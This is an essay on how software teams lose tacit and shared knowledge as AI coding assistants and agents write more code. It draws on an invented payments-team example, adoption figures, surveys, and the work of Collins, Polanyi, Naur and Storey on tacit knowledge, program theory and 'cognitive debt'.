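# How engineering teams lose shared knowledge when AI writes the code

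## Where an engineering team keeps its knowledge, and what changes when AI writes the code

A software team can keep a large system running only because its members know a good deal about it that isn't written down. They know which warning is harmless, why a strange piece of code has to stay, and whom to ask about the billing database. They learned most of this by writing the code, asking questions, reading each other's changes and hearing what went wrong last time. AI systems now do part of that work, and it is unclear what will happen to the team's knowledge as they do more of it. One worry is that the team will lose so much of it that nobody can explain the system. But the old ways of sharing knowledge were slow and left gaps, and an AI system that can search every file in minutes may be more useful than a busy colleague.

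A team keeps its program in a repository, a shared store of files that also preserves every earlier version. A developer changes the program by making a commit, a saved set of edits with the author's name, the date and a short message. On most teams, the developer then opens a pull request, a proposal to merge the change into the shared code. In code review, a colleague reads the proposal, asks questions, and approves it or sends it back. Some teams also practise pair programming, in which two developers work on the same task at one screen. Once the change is merged, somebody deploys it, using a tool to copy the new version onto the machines that serve customers.

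Developers use two kinds of AI tool in this routine. A coding assistant, such as GitHub Copilot, suggests code as the developer types or answers questions in a chat window. A coding agent takes an instruction in plain language, then plans, edits files and runs tests by itself, often until it has a pull request ready for someone to review.

Part of a team's knowledge is in artefacts, meaning the code, the documents, and the tickets in which engineers track bugs and tasks. Another part is in individual heads, including tacit knowledge, which a person uses but has not put into words, or cannot. The rest is in relations between people, meaning who asks whom and who is known for knowing what. Psychologists call a group's division of knowledge, together with its shared awareness of who knows what, transactive memory. Relations are easy to overlook because they leave little trace, but a team that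 keeps every document and every employee can still lose the use of that knowledge if nobody remembers whom to ask.

### A failed deployment, twice

In this invented example, a team of six engineers runs the payments service of an online shop. Their deployment tool is unreliable. It sometimes stops halfway, and sometimes prints an error after a deployment that succeeded. The script that drives it pauses for ninety seconds between shutting down the old version of the service and starting the new one. No comment explains the pause, which is ten years old, and the message on the commit that added it is just "fix". Gwen, who has been on the team for eleven years, knows it was added because the bank's gateway used to hold the old connection open for up to a minute after a shutdown. When the new version connected too early, the bank charged some customers twice. Nobody has checked whether the gateway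 still behaves that way.

Suppose Oskar, who joined in the spring, deploys a small change before the team starts using AI, and the deployment times out. He reads the log, then a wiki page about a version of the tool that the team dropped years ago. He asks Farid, who says that the tool does this and that he should run it again. It fails again. Farid looks at the script, recognises a pause that Gwen added, and sends Oskar to her. Gwen tells him about the weekend of the double charges. Then they raise the tool's time limit together and leave the pause alone. She also shows him which line in the log to check to tell a real failure from a false one. Oskar opens a pull request, and Farid, reviewing it, asks him to add a comment explaining the pause. When Oskar mentions this at the next morning's meeting, a fourth engineer admits that she had been about to delete the pause.

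The repair was one line. It took Oskar perhaps two hours and his colleagues another hour in total, which is a very long time for such a small change. But Oskar now knows about the bank and knows to ask Gwen about such things. Gwen has learned that the tool is getting worse, and the repository now has a comment that had been missing for ten years.

Suppose Oskar instead pastes the same error into a coding agent and asks for a fix. The agent searches the log, the script and the commit history, and proposes a change within minutes. It might delete the pause, since the pause pushes the deployment over the time limit and no test covers it (the test environment doesn't connect to a real bank). If the agent does well, it keeps the pause, raises the limit and opens a pull request. Farid approves it, the deployment succeeds by half past three, and Gwen never hears about the failure.

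The deployment works just as it did before. Several conversations, though, have not happened:

- Oskar does not ask Farid, so he does not hear how the tool tends to misbehave.
- Farid does not send him to Gwen, so Oskar does not learn that she is the one to ask about the bank.
- Gwen does not tell the story of the double charges, and does not find out that the tool is failing more often.
- Nobody sits with Oskar at one screen, where he would have learned to read the log.
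- Nobody raises the matter the next morning, and the engineer who meant to delete the pause still means to.

Code review continues, at least in form, but Farid's questions now go to someone who did not write the change. Kainan and Hershman (2026) argue in *Agentic process evidence* that the usual controls on a change assumed an author who "stayed with the change" and whom a colleague could question later, whereas an agent's session ends "leaving no colleague to ask". They work at JFrog, a software company, and make the case for signed logs of agent sessions; their concern is accountability and security more than learning. But their observation also applies to learning. If Farid wants to know why the new limit is ten minutes and not five, Oskar can go back to the agent or guess.

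When firms used AI agents, code reviews drew more comments and took longer, and a larger share of changes needed revision. These findings come from *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm* (Chen and Stratton, 2026), which used 300 million work events from 718 firms, including coding activity, tickets and calendar entries, and compared firms that adopted AI tools at different times. The data don't depend on anyone's impressions, and they are evidence against the simplest version of the worry, that engineers stop discussing code. It is less clear how much the extra comments teach anyone. Oskar can hand a comment straight to his agent, which fixes the problem without his learning much, and however many comments he gets on the time limit, the double charges won't come up unless Gwen happens to be the reviewer.

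The example also makes the old way look better than it was, since Oskar would have been stuck if Gwen had been on holiday. In *Beyond the Commit*, Chen, He and colleagues (2026) interviewed 11 developers and managers at the bank BNY Mellon. One described getting help before Copilot as "poking people individually" and then working through Google and Stack Overflow, a website where programmers answer each other's questions. Several interviewees welcomed being more self-sufficient. But interviewees also discussed technical expertise and a sense of ownership over the work, which are longer-term matters that a count of hours saved would miss.

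### How much of the code AI now writes

It is hard to say exactly how common Oskar's second afternoon has become, because the available figures measure different things. The best-known figure comes from Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, who stated on 22 April 2026 that AI generates 75% of the company's new code and that engineers approve it. That was up from 50% the previous autumn and 25% in 2024, according to Semafor's *Google CEO says 75% of company's new code is AI-generated* (2026). Pichai also called the workflow "truly agentic", with engineers supervising agents where they used to prompt an assistant. The percentage covers only new code at one company. It excludes existing code, which is most of what a team like Gwen's maintains.

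Estimates from outside Google are lower and less precise. EconoTimes' *Google Says AI Generated 75% of Its New Code* (2026) cites Pichai's number alongside a survey by Sonar, a company that sells code-checking software. Sonar's 1,149 respondents, who wrote code or managed people who did, estimated the AI share at 42% on average for 2025. That figure includes code that AI "significantly assisted" as well as code it generated. As EconoTimes points out, neither number gives the share for the industry as a whole, which remains unmeasured.

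The broadest count comes from GitHub's *Octoverse* (2026), the yearly statistics of the largest site for hosting repositories. Rojas (2026), in *GitHub's own data shows coding agents opened 110 million pull requests*, reports that more than 40% of pull requests on the site in September 2026 began as an agent's first draft, up from 17% in March. A one-line fix counts the same as a thousand-line feature, and a person may have rewritten the agent's draft before merging it. GitHub counts only the agents it can detect, so the true share could be higher. About 87% of the agents' pull requests touch more than one file, compared with 79% of the rest.

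Agents opened 110 million pull requests that September, about six times the March number. A rough calculation from these figures suggests that pull requests with no detected agent also grew, from around 90 million in March to as many as 165 million in September. So agents seem to have mostly added to the pull requests people write rather than replaced them, unless many of the remaining authors were using agents that went undetected.

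AI World's *AI agents are increasingly writing open source software code* (2026) used a narrower count and found a much smaller share. It tracked pull requests that list an agent as co-author across a million repositories of critical open-source software, and their share rose from 2% in October 2025 to 10% in May 2026. The earlier cut-off and different choice of projects probably explain much of the gap with GitHub's 40%, and the stricter test of what counts as an agent's work may too. Both shares are rising. None of these counts, including Google's, measures how much of the merged code anyone on the team understands.

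### What engineers report about their own work

In *The Impact of AI Coding Assistants on Software Engineering*, Vella and Blincoe (2026) surveyed professional engineers who already used AI coding assistants. The first survey, in October 2024, had 158 eligible respondents, and the second, in April 2025, had 101; 95 people were eligible in both. Respondents lived in 28 countries, but 41% of the first group were in New Zealand, where both researchers work. The central question was whether respondents felt they spent more or less time on each of six tasks when using an assistant.

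In the second round, 82% reported spending less time writing code, and 2% reported more. The first figure had already been about 80% six months earlier, which left little room for a further fall in writing time. Among the people whom Vella and Blincoe could compare across both rounds, neither the time spent writing code nor the time spent on any other single task changed significantly. But the balance shifted from making code towards checking it. The researchers averaged each person's answers for designing, writing and restructuring code, and subtracted that from the average for reviewing, testing and debugging. On the five-point scale, the difference rose from 0.26 to 0.53, a moderate and statistically significant effect (p = 0.006).

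Reviewing was the only task that took more time on average. It scored 3.15, where 3 means no change, which is too small an increase to show that engineers swapped writing for reviewing hour by hour. In the open-ended answers, people described instructing the assistant, judging its output, and correcting it, which suggests where some of the effort went. Vella and Blincoe propose the name "supervisory engineering work" for these tasks because they fit none of the usual categories. In both rounds, 84% felt more productive.

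Some answers relate more directly to shared knowledge. One engineer called AI assistants "my first source of information". But the habits people described giving up were mostly searching the web and visiting Stack Overflow, so this is weak evidence that they had stopped asking colleagues. Another engineer trusted heavy AI users "much less to know what exactly their code is doing". The share of respondents whose main concern was maintainability, roughly how easily people can change the code later, rose from 3% to 19%.

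These findings are all self-reported perceptions. Nobody timed the respondents or examined their logs, and developers can misjudge their own time badly. Vella and Blincoe cite a small randomised trial in which AI tools lengthened tasks by 19% while the developers believed they had saved 20%. Logged activity offers some support for the general direction. In a study of open-source projects by Xu and colleagues, which Vella and Blincoe also cite, core developers reviewed 6.5% more code after Copilot arrived, and their output of original code fell by 19%. The survey ended in April 2025, before agents were common, so some engineers probably write even less code now than it suggests. Spending less time writing code is a reason to look for a loss of knowledge, but the survey did not test what anyone knew, so other evidence is needed to show that loss.

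### Four forms of knowledge erosion

Knowledge erosion is a fall in what a team can know, find or do without outside help. It can happen in four ways, all of which could affect the payments team. Knowledge may never form, as when the agent repairs the deployment and Oskar never learns about the bank. It may fade, as it has for Farid, who heard the story once but hasn't needed it for years and now remembers only that the pause is Gwen's. It may leave with Gwen when she retires. Or the team may lose track of who has it. This would happen if Gwen moved to the fraud department and the people who knew to ask her then left, even though she still remembered everything and would gladly answer.

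A manager can plan for a departure because it has a date. Knowledge that never formed is much harder to notice, because there is no moment when anyone lost it. Detecting the gap would require comparing the actual team with a hypothetical one in which Oskar had asked around. This is the problem that AI affects most directly. Nobody on the team may ever have known why code that an agent wrote last week works the way it does.

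The words "without outside help" matter because an agent supplied by another company counts as outside help. A team can therefore ship faster than ever while its knowledge erodes. That loss can matter even if the agent is always available. On the payments team, for example, Gwen knows the reason for the pause, but it isn't written in any file, so an agent with access to every file still can't find it.

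## Tacit knowledge: what engineers know and do not write down

Gwen could write down the reason for the ninety-second pause in two sentences. She would find it harder to explain how she can tell from a page of log output roughly where a fault is, and harder still to explain how she decides which faults can wait until Monday. All of this is tacit knowledge. Much of the argument about AI and engineering knowledge depends on whether people like Gwen cannot put this knowledge into words or simply have not done so, because if they can, an afternoon of writing is enough to record it.

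### Knowing how, and knowing more than we can tell

In *The Concept of Mind* (1949), the philosopher Gilbert Ryle distinguished knowing that something is true from knowing how to do something. In software examples from the engineering blog of Capgemini, a consultancy, a developer may know that a function returns a true-or-false value, and know how to write code that works. Ryle was arguing against the idea that people act skilfully by consulting a rule and following it. He argued that picking a suitable rule and applying it sensibly also takes skill. If that skill depended on consulting another rule, people would need a further rule for that one, and so on, and could never begin. So at some point a person must be able to act without consulting a rule. Peter Naur later drew on Ryle for his account of program theory.

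The same difficulty applies to a runbook, the list of steps a team keeps for handling a known problem. An engineer who has memorised it still has to recognise when she is facing that problem. A second page on how to recognise the problem would help, but she would have to interpret that page too.

Michael Polanyi wrote in *The Tacit Dimension* (1966) that "we can know more than we can tell". People can recognise a familiar face among a thousand others, for example, but can't say how. Polanyi's explanation was that people rely on some things without attending to them. A blind man tapping along a street attends to the kerb at the end of his stick and relies on the pressure in his palm. If he switched his attention to his palm, he would lose track of the kerb. Similarly, a pianist who starts watching her own fingers may find that she can't play. Polanyi thought all knowledge has a part that people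 rely on in this way. This includes written knowledge, because a reader has to understand the text and see how to apply it.

Harry Collins, a sociologist at Cardiff University, has studied tacit knowledge since the early 1970s. In *Tacit and Explicit Knowledge*, Collins (2010) points out that the dictionary uses "tacit" for what people have not said, while Polanyi used it for what they cannot say. He says writers on the subject keep switching between the two meanings. He therefore divides tacit knowledge into three kinds, relational, somatic and collective, according to what stops people from making it explicit.

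### Sorting what the payments team knows

Relational tacit knowledge stays unwritten because of the relations between people, such as when someone is keeping a secret or doesn't realise what a colleague needs to know. Collins writes in *Analysing Tacit Knowledge*, his reply to two reviews of the book, that it is tacit "for no deep reason" and that people can easily make it explicit, at least a bit at a time. Suppose the payments service stops trying a charge after three failures. Gwen chose three because the bank locks the shop's account after a fourth failure within a minute. A one-line comment beside the number would record the whole reason, but nobody wrote one because everyone on the team at the time knew it, and nobody has asked since.

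Somatic tacit knowledge depends on the human body and brain. The standard example is riding a bicycle. A physicist can write out the mechanics of balancing, but a rider can't use them while riding. Collins thinks people could in principle make this kind of knowledge explicit by working out the mechanism or building a machine that does the same thing.

Gwen's sense of where a bug lies is tacit knowledge, though not a perfect example of it. When a payment fails, she opens the currency-rounding code before she can say why. This skill comes from years of practice, though it isn't physical like cycling. She can't recite it, but a good interviewer can get her to explain some of it. In *From Junior to Senior*, Feng, Yun and Wang (2026) interviewed five senior engineers using applied cognitive task analysis, a method in which an expert breaks a job into steps and identifies the hard judgement at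 each one. One engineer described an infinite loop that ran unnoticed in a live web application because the software suppressed the error messages. The researchers hid error messages in the same way in a debugging exercise for ten junior engineers. So seniors can describe at least some of these judgements in an hour. Reading the description usefully gives a junior one more thing to check, but it doesn't give them Gwen's habit of looking in the right place first.

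People acquire collective tacit knowledge only by living in a group. Collins's example is the rule "do not walk too close to others in the street". How close is too close depends on the circumstances, and rules for recognising the circumstances would need rules of their own, as in Ryle's argument. An engineering team has something similar in its sense of which risks the company accepts. Farid knows that a slow checkout page on a Sunday night can wait, but a double charge can't. He also knows that nobody changes the payment code in the week before the big sale unless the finance department asks. He could write those three rules down, but the next case will be a little different from all of them, and he will still know what to do. Collins allows that somebody may one day explain how people do this, but he claims that we can't foresee how.

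The three kinds usually come mixed together, and Collins notes that they feel the same to the person learning them. Engineers often call all of it "tribal knowledge", a term that doesn't distinguish the retry limit from Farid's sense of risk.

### The laser that nobody could build from a paper

Collins arrived at these categories long after *The TEA Set* (1974), the study that made his name. In early 1970 a Canadian defence laboratory announced the TEA laser, a gas laser that worked at atmospheric pressure. It was neither large nor very expensive, and someone who had built one before could assemble the simpler version in a few days. By the summer of 1971, Collins had found seven British laboratories that had built one or were trying to. He interviewed their members and later visited the North American laboratories that had helped bring the technique to Britain.

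Several people he spoke to had tried to work from written sources alone, including unpublished drafts and internal reports, but none had succeeded. A member of the Canadian laboratory told him that a published article gave enough to prove the result but "never enough to enable anyone else to do it". The laboratories that succeeded had visited a working laser, telephoned the people who ran it, or sent somebody to work there for a while. Even then, the first attempt after a visit often failed, and they had to go back with more questions.

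Some of the knowledge missing from the papers was ordinary. In Physics Today's *Harry Collins on acquiring and using scientific knowledge*, Collins describes a builder who works from a circuit diagram and naturally puts the heavy capacitor on the bench. The wire from the capacitor to the top electrode is then too long, and the laser doesn't work. Anyone who had visited a working laboratory would have seen a metal frame holding the capacitor up near the electrode.

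The electrodes caused a different problem. The laboratory that supplied the design provided equations for their shape and gave the impression that they had to be machined very precisely. One laboratory found this impossible. But another British group had built a working laser with electrodes filed roughly to shape from templates, and an American group had built one with lengths of aluminium banister rail. Collins estimated that better cooperation would have saved about six months and £2,000.

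Often the experts themselves didn't know which details mattered. One successful laser depended on a transformer's inductance, which people then thought insignificant. A visitor from the Canadian laboratory noticed the dependence only because of his previous experience. Twice, people tried to learn from someone who had all the details but had never built the laser, and failed. A coding agent that has read every document about a system is in a similar position to that person, with the large difference that it can run the program and see what breaks.

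The study is weaker evidence that some knowledge can never be written down. The laboratories were competing, and some scientists answered a visitor's questions but volunteered nothing more. The early articles were published mainly to claim priority. A later article included scale drawings and manufacturers' part numbers. When Collins wrote, an American laboratory was trying to build a laser from it, although its staff had first telephoned the authors and changed the electrode material as a result. Decades later, Collins classed much of the laser builders' tacit knowledge as relational. The study does show that personal contact passed on things the documents of the time lacked, and that their writers couldn't always have known what to add.

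Unlike a laser, a program can be copied exactly, so a team rarely needs tacit knowledge to reproduce its system. It needs that knowledge to change the system or decide whether something odd is a problem.

### Can a skill disappear altogether?

In *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons*, MacKenzie and Spinardi (1995) argued that knowledge could die out if it passes only from person to person. Their example was nuclear weapons, which most people assume the world can't forget how to build. Textbook physics will survive anything short of social catastrophe. But they argued that if designers stopped work and trained no successors, a later generation would have to reinvent much of the craft rather than simply copy it.

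The pair give fuller evidence in a chapter of MacKenzie's *Knowing Machines*. They interviewed nearly fifty current and retired members of the American weapons laboratories. The designers had simulation programs of up to a million lines but said they still needed judgement to know which results to trust. One had tried to put that judgement into a classified textbook and gave up because it was "too dynamic". A new designer needed five years to become useful and perhaps ten to train fully, and in the late 1980s the country had about fifty good designers. Factories sent designers reports of parts with small nicks and scratches so that the designers could decide which flaws mattered. One laboratory handled 150 to 200 such requests a month for each weapon system. Younger designers learned by working beside senior ones and asking them to review their results, much as Oskar would learn from Farid.

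Other countries' atomic bomb programmes give some support for this. A spy passed the Soviet Union a detailed description of the first American bomb, and Soviet designers set out to copy it. Mackenzie and Spinardi, in *Isn't it time we forgot about the atomic bomb?*, report that copying it took four years, slightly longer than the original project, despite Stalin's backing. Britain also took longer than the American project, although several British scientists had worked on that project.

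Other factors complicate these comparisons. Soviet engineers had to create an industry to produce plutonium in a country ruined by war, which would have taken years even with perfect instructions. MacKenzie concedes that some of the designers' testimony was part of a campaign against a ban on nuclear testing, which gave them a reason to stress judgement over computers. He also reports that the first tests of the later nuclear states all seem to have worked, which counts against the idea that the skill is very hard to acquire without a teacher. Nautilus' *How Three Students Designed an Atomic Bomb* describes a more direct test, an American experiment in which three young physicists with no weapons experience tried to produce a credible design from unclassified material. They succeeded, but only on paper, and much of the skill that MacKenzie and Spinardi describe lies in building the weapon.

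So "loss" here means that people would have to relearn what was known, with an effort that is hard to predict. This reasonably describes what a software team faces when the last person who understood a system has left. The team can usually work it out again, but it may repeat the double charges while doing so.

### Nonaka's bread machine and Tsoukas's objection

Management writers have been more hopeful about getting tacit knowledge onto paper. In *The Knowledge-Creating Company* (1995), Ikujiro Nonaka and Hirotaka Takeuchi argued that firms innovate by converting knowledge back and forth between tacit and explicit forms. They named four conversions:

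- Socialisation: one person picks up another's tacit knowledge by working alongside them.
- Externalisation: somebody puts tacit knowledge into words, a metaphor or a model.
- Combination: people put existing documents or data together into something new.
- Internalisation: somebody practises what a document describes until it becomes second nature.

Nonaka and Takeuchi's best-known case is a home bread machine that the Japanese firm Matsushita was developing in the 1980s. The machine kneaded badly. Ikuko Tanaka, a software developer, trained with the head baker of an Osaka hotel and noticed that he twisted the dough as he stretched it. She described the movement to the engineers as a "twisting stretch", and they added ribs inside the machine to imitate it. In their terms, Tanaka had socialised and then externalised the baker's knowledge.

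Haridimos Tsoukas, an organisation theorist, argued in *Do We Really Understand Tacit Knowledge?* (2003) that Nonaka and Takeuchi misread Polanyi by treating tacit knowledge as explicit knowledge that has not yet been put into words. For Polanyi, tacit knowledge is whatever a person relies on while attending to something else. A baker, for example, relies on the feel of the dough while attending to the loaf. The baker can describe that feel, but a trainee who reads "twisting stretch" still has to learn to knead. Tsoukas concluded that people show tacit knowledge in what they do and cannot convert it into explicit knowledge, though they can talk about what they are doing and point out things others have missed.

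Collins agrees with Tsoukas that Nonaka and Takeuchi's idea of tacit knowledge is too narrow, because it covers only the relational kind. He has less trouble with the bread-making machine itself, since he thinks engineers can mechanise much of what a master baker does. But he thinks they can't mechanise the judgement of how far a loaf may fall short and still be acceptable, because that depends on the people who eat bread.

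Nonaka's account fits well when a team wants a script that deploys the service the way Gwen does, because her description only has to be good enough for the script to work. If the team wants a second person who can do what Gwen does, Tsoukas is right that the description is only a start. Sometimes the missing knowledge involves no skill, and a written note can supply all of it, as Oskar's comment about the bank does in the deployment script.

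### From less shared work to lost knowledge

The argument that AI erodes tacit knowledge has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Some of what a team knows is tacit.
2. Tacit knowledge passes between people through shared work.
3. AI use reduces shared work.
4. So less tacit knowledge passes on.

The first premise is safe as long as it doesn't specify the kind of tacit knowledge. Any team has retry limits that nobody has explained. Collective tacit knowledge is more controversial. Turner (2013), in *Taking the collective out of tacit knowledge*, argues that Collins's evidence shows only that people interact, not that a group holds knowledge beyond what its members hold. On that view, Gwen and Farid each have their own sense of acceptable risk, and the two match because they have spent years correcting each other. This hardly weakens the erosion argument, since Turner also explains the ability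 by social interaction. It may even make the worry more concrete, because if colleagues stop correcting each other, their standards can drift apart without anyone noticing.

The second premise is true if it means that shared work is one good way to acquire tacit knowledge, but too strong if it means the only way. The bomb programmes re-created a good deal of knowledge by trial and error, and an engineer working alone can learn plenty by breaking things. Shared work can also happen at a distance. The laser builders got part of what they needed by telephone, and Collins and Thorne (2026), in *Large Language Models and Scientific Discourse*, count emails and texts as conversation once people know each other from meeting face to face.

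Contact between people seems hard to replace when neither side knows what is missing. An editorial in Nature describes Western researchers who couldn't match a Russian group's measurements, which depended on a lightly greased thread. They tried various lubricants for years before they saw that one of the Russians sometimes greased the thread by running it across the bridge of his nose. Anyone could have written this down in a line, but first somebody had to see him do it and realise that it mattered.

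The third premise has less support. Discussion in code review grew at the firms that Chen and Stratton studied, and the engineers in Vella and Blincoe's study had mostly given up web searches. The junior engineers in the study by Feng and colleagues valued AI for basic questions but still relied on discussion with people for deeper context. If that pattern is general, AI is mainly replacing the conversations that taught least. But there were only ten of these junior engineers, and the researchers found them through LinkedIn and referrals. It's also hard to know in advance which questions are basic. For example, Oskar's question about an error message led to the story of the double charges.

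The three premises support the conclusion only if the shared work a team gives up taught people something and nothing replaces it. A team could halve its joint work and still pass on more than before if it used some of the saved time well, for instance by having Gwen talk the others through one bad incident a month. Feng and colleagues suggest that seniors should deliberately pass on their intuition and critical thinking, and that juniors should record and justify their important prompts so that a senior can review the reasoning along with the code. Busy teams may not do any of this, and nothing will go wrong straight away if they don't, because Gwen and her knowledge are still there. A year of using agents without trouble is therefore little evidence of whether a team's tacit knowledge is eroding.

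### If most of it could simply be written down

A sceptic can accept much of this and still think that the worry is overblown. Most of what engineers call tribal knowledge looks relational: the retry limit, the pause, the setting that nobody dares to change. Collins's later view of his own laser study points the same way. If the knowledge is tacit for no deep reason, the team has a record-keeping problem, and AI might well help with it. An agent could go through the code, list every number without an explanation, and put the list in front of Gwen. (Whether such records would stay accurate, and whether anyone would read them, is a further question.)

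This seems right about a large part of the problem, though nobody has measured how large. But it depends on somebody knowing what to ask. Collins calls the usual obstacle "mismatched saliences", where an expert doesn't mention something because she doesn't realise the other person needs it. An agent can flag an odd number in a file, but it can't flag something that left no trace there, such as a step Gwen always does by hand. Oskar wrote the comment about the bank only because a failed deployment had sent him to his colleagues. Relational knowledge can erode if fewer occasions prompt people to write it down, even though each piece would fit in a sentence.

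The sceptic can also point out that AI systems now pick up regularities that nobody has stated, so tacit knowledge is no longer out of their reach just because it is unwritten. Collins (2024) concedes much of this in *Why artificial intelligence needs sociology of knowledge*. For decades, programmers built AI by interviewing experts and encoding their rules, and the programs failed in part because people know when to break a rule. Language models learn from how people use language, which he calls "much closer to human socialisation". A model trained on many code reviews might learn that reviewers distrust an unexplained pause in a script, even if no style guide mentions it. With access to the payments team's history, it might also learn that changes to the bank connection don't go in until Gwen has seen them.

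Collins and Thorne reply that the written record leaves out the conversations in which experts form their judgement. In one survey, Collins sent some gravitational-wave physicists a paper attacking the standard design of their detectors. The author was a physics professor, and one respondent called the paper professionally done, but all the physicists decided not to follow it up. They had never heard of the author or the journal, and the paper resembled a type of anti-relativity argument that their field had stopped taking seriously. Collins and Thorne argue that physicists learn to make such choices mostly by talking within a closed group, and that language models don't currently have access to those conversations.

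Farid got his sense of acceptable risk in a similar way, from the meeting after the double charges and from seeing which later mistakes made the director angry and which she let go. An agent reading the repository would find the fix but not the argument about it. The company's written policy might not help much, since it probably describes every incident as serious.

As a claim about what AI can't learn, this reply holds only while models lack access to a team's conversations. A team that records its meetings, or has most of its arguments in a chat channel, has already put much of that talk where a model could read it. Collins also argues that deep enough immersion in a group's language can produce a fluency that tests can't distinguish from a full member's. He thinks training on the internet falls short of this, mainly because a model has had nothing like a child's upbringing in a family,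 where people learn the difference between truth and lies. That is a reason to doubt a model's honesty, but it's less clear why it would stop a model from learning how people at one company feel about a late-night deployment.

Collective tacit knowledge supports a better reply, one that doesn't depend on the limits of AI. A company's standard for acceptable risk is whatever its people are in fact prepared to accept, and they maintain it by deciding cases together. Suppose an agent could predict exactly what Gwen's team would have decided last year. The deployments would go well, but Oskar would get no practice at deciding, and when the business changed he would be ill-prepared to see that last year's answer no longer applied. This loss would count as knowledge erosion even if customers never noticed it.

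Collins also worries that language models may socialise people to fit in with the models. He was thinking of truth and falsehood in public life, but engineers who spend most of their reviewing time on agents' code could also come to see the agents' usual practices as normal, including how the agents handle risk.

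## The theory of a program: understanding built by writing it

Gwen knows why the payments service records every charge in two places, and what would go wrong if somebody removed one as redundant. This knowledge would be useless in any other job. Programmers have usually learned this kind of thing by writing the program, so it seems especially at risk when an agent writes the code.

Peter Naur's *Programming as Theory Building* (1985) is the classic account of how programmers build understanding by writing a program. Naur, a Danish computer scientist, thought programmers' main product was their own understanding of how the program deals with some activity in the world. He was arguing against the view that they produce texts, meaning code and its documentation. He called this understanding a theory, borrowing the term from the philosopher Gilbert Ryle. A person has a theory of something if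 she can do it well and can also explain it, justify it and answer questions about it. A theory in this sense needn't be abstract, and even planning where to put furniture can involve one.

A programmer who has the theory of a program can do three things that, according to Naur, go beyond anything in the documents:

- She can explain how the program relates to the world. For any part of the code, she can say what it deals with, and for anything that happens in the business, she can say where the program handles it, if it does.
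- She can explain why each part is the way it is.
- She can work out how best to change the program when somebody wants something new, because she sees how the new demand resembles what the program already does.

Suppose the shop decides to sell gift cards. Gwen sees that a gift card is money the shop owes a customer, much like a refund that hasn't gone out yet. The service already tracks pending refunds, so her change is only forty lines long. An engineer without the theory might build a separate gift-card system next to the old one, and it would pass the same tests. But when the tax rules changed a year later, somebody would have to update both systems.

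The third ability matters most to Naur's argument. Many changes can produce the same behaviour, but some fit the program's design and others are just patches. He thought that only someone with the theory could tell which was which, and that nobody could reduce this skill to rules. It depends on noticing similarities, and people can't state the criteria for those, just as they can't for recognising faces or the taste of wine.

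### What happened to the compiler

Naur's main evidence is a story about a compiler, a program that translates code into instructions a machine can run. A team he calls group A had written a good one. Group B wanted to extend it to a slightly larger language on a different computer. They arranged for group A's help and received the annotated code, much written discussion of the design, and personal advice.

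B sent its plans to A for review. Several of the major ones made no use of facilities that the compiler already had and that its documentation covered at length. Instead, B proposed patches that would have destroyed the design's "power and simplicity". A's members saw this instantly and suggested simple solutions within the existing structure. B took the advice and got the compiler it wanted.

The lasting damage came afterwards, when other programmers in B's organisation took over the compiler without A's guidance. About ten years later, a member of A found that the original structure was still visible but that many kinds of additions had made it ineffective.

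Naur also describes a system of about 200,000 lines that monitored industrial production. The programmers who installed it and traced its faults had worked with it full-time for years. They relied on what they knew and on the annotated code, and couldn't think of any other documentation that would help. The customers' programmers had the documentation and full guidance, yet they regularly ran into problems that the first group could easily solve.

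These cases show that capable people with good documents can miss what the people who wrote the program see at once. The compiler case shows this especially well because B had the pages about the existing facilities but apparently didn't see that they applied to its own problem.

Naur's two stories can't establish his broader claim that the essential part of a program can't be written down at all. They came from his own experience or from people who were involved, and neither includes a comparison. Group B might have done better with another month to study the code, and Group A might have let its own design decay over ten years of deadlines. Naur complained that nobody had tested programming methods in controlled experiments, but he had no experiment to support his own view. His argument from similarity is also weaker now that software can recognise faces.

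Naur argues from this view that a program is alive while a team that has its theory controls changes to it. The program dies when that team breaks up. It may still run and produce useful results, and people notice its death only when they ask for a change and nobody can respond intelligently. A new team revives the program by rebuilding its theory. Naur first calls revival from documents alone "strictly impossible", but then says that new teams nearly always have some other knowledge and that revival is "at best costly". He would rather the new team discarded the code and solved the problem afresh.

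The milder claim is more plausible, and it fits the history of the bomb programmes, whose designers relearned a good deal at some expense. But Naur assumed that somebody had understood the program at the start. If an agent writes a service and nobody studies it, no team has ever had the theory, so by his definition the program was never alive, even if customers use it every day.

### Cognitive debt

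In February 2026 Margaret-Anne Storey, who studies software teams at the University of Victoria in Canada, used Naur's idea to explain what had gone wrong in one of her courses, where students build a start-up's product in a single term. In the Tech Lead Journal interview *From Technical Debt to Triple Debt*, she recalls that in September 2025 her teaching assistant showed the class how to build in minutes what had taken him a whole term the year before. She encouraged the students to use AI and told them to write down their requirements and design decisions.

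Storey's students started faster than any class she had taught. By week seven or eight, one team could no longer make simple changes without breaking something else. The students blamed messy code, but when Storey questioned them, nobody could explain why they had made certain design decisions or how the parts were meant to fit together. They also didn't seem to know which of them knew what. LeadDev's *AI coding creates two kinds of debt. You're only measuring one* (2026) reports that on one team, a single student had supervised the AI while the others lost track of the code, and that student couldn't change it safely either.

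Storey called the problem cognitive debt, after technical debt, an older term for the extra work that shortcuts in code cause later. Cognitive debt is the gap that opens when a system changes faster than its team's shared understanding of it. A team can accumulate it without anyone forgetting anything, for example when agents double the size of the system.

The story is weak evidence about AI because it comes from a teacher's recollection, with no comparison class, and student teams also got stuck before they had AI. The code may well have been messy too. But Storey directly saw the students fail Naur's test, since they couldn't explain, justify or change the program.

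She later added a third kind of debt. Storey (2026), in *From Technical Debt to Cognitive and Intent Debt*, distinguishes the three by where the problem lies:

| Debt | Where it lies | What is wrong | On the payments team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical | The code | Shortcuts make the program hard to change | Somebody has copied the pause into four scripts |
| Cognitive | People | The team can't explain the program or predict what a change will do | Only Gwen knows what the pause is for |
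| Intent | Documents, tests and other records | Goals, limits and reasons are missing | The commit message is just "fix" |

Each kind of debt can make the others worse. Oskar can't understand the pause because the commit message doesn't explain it, so he may work around it badly and leave the script messier for the next person. An agent would have the same trouble. Storey expects AI to reduce technical debt, because it is good at cleaning up code and writing tests, but she expects the other two kinds to grow. If she is right, managers will be less able than before to judge from clean code whether the team can safely change it.

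The terminology isn't settled yet. "Comprehension debt" usually means the gap between the code developers can produce with AI and the code they understand. Storey's "cognitive debt" means nearly the same thing, but it refers to the gaps a whole team accumulates. Other researchers had already used "cognitive debt" for the weaker brain activity they measured in people who wrote essays with ChatGPT.

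Some engineers replied that this was just poor discipline, and that clear specifications and careful reviews would prevent it. Storey agreed in principle but answered that AI makes adding to a system so easy that even a disciplined team has to hold itself back. She thinks the problem existed before AI, but argues that it now builds up faster and is harder to notice.

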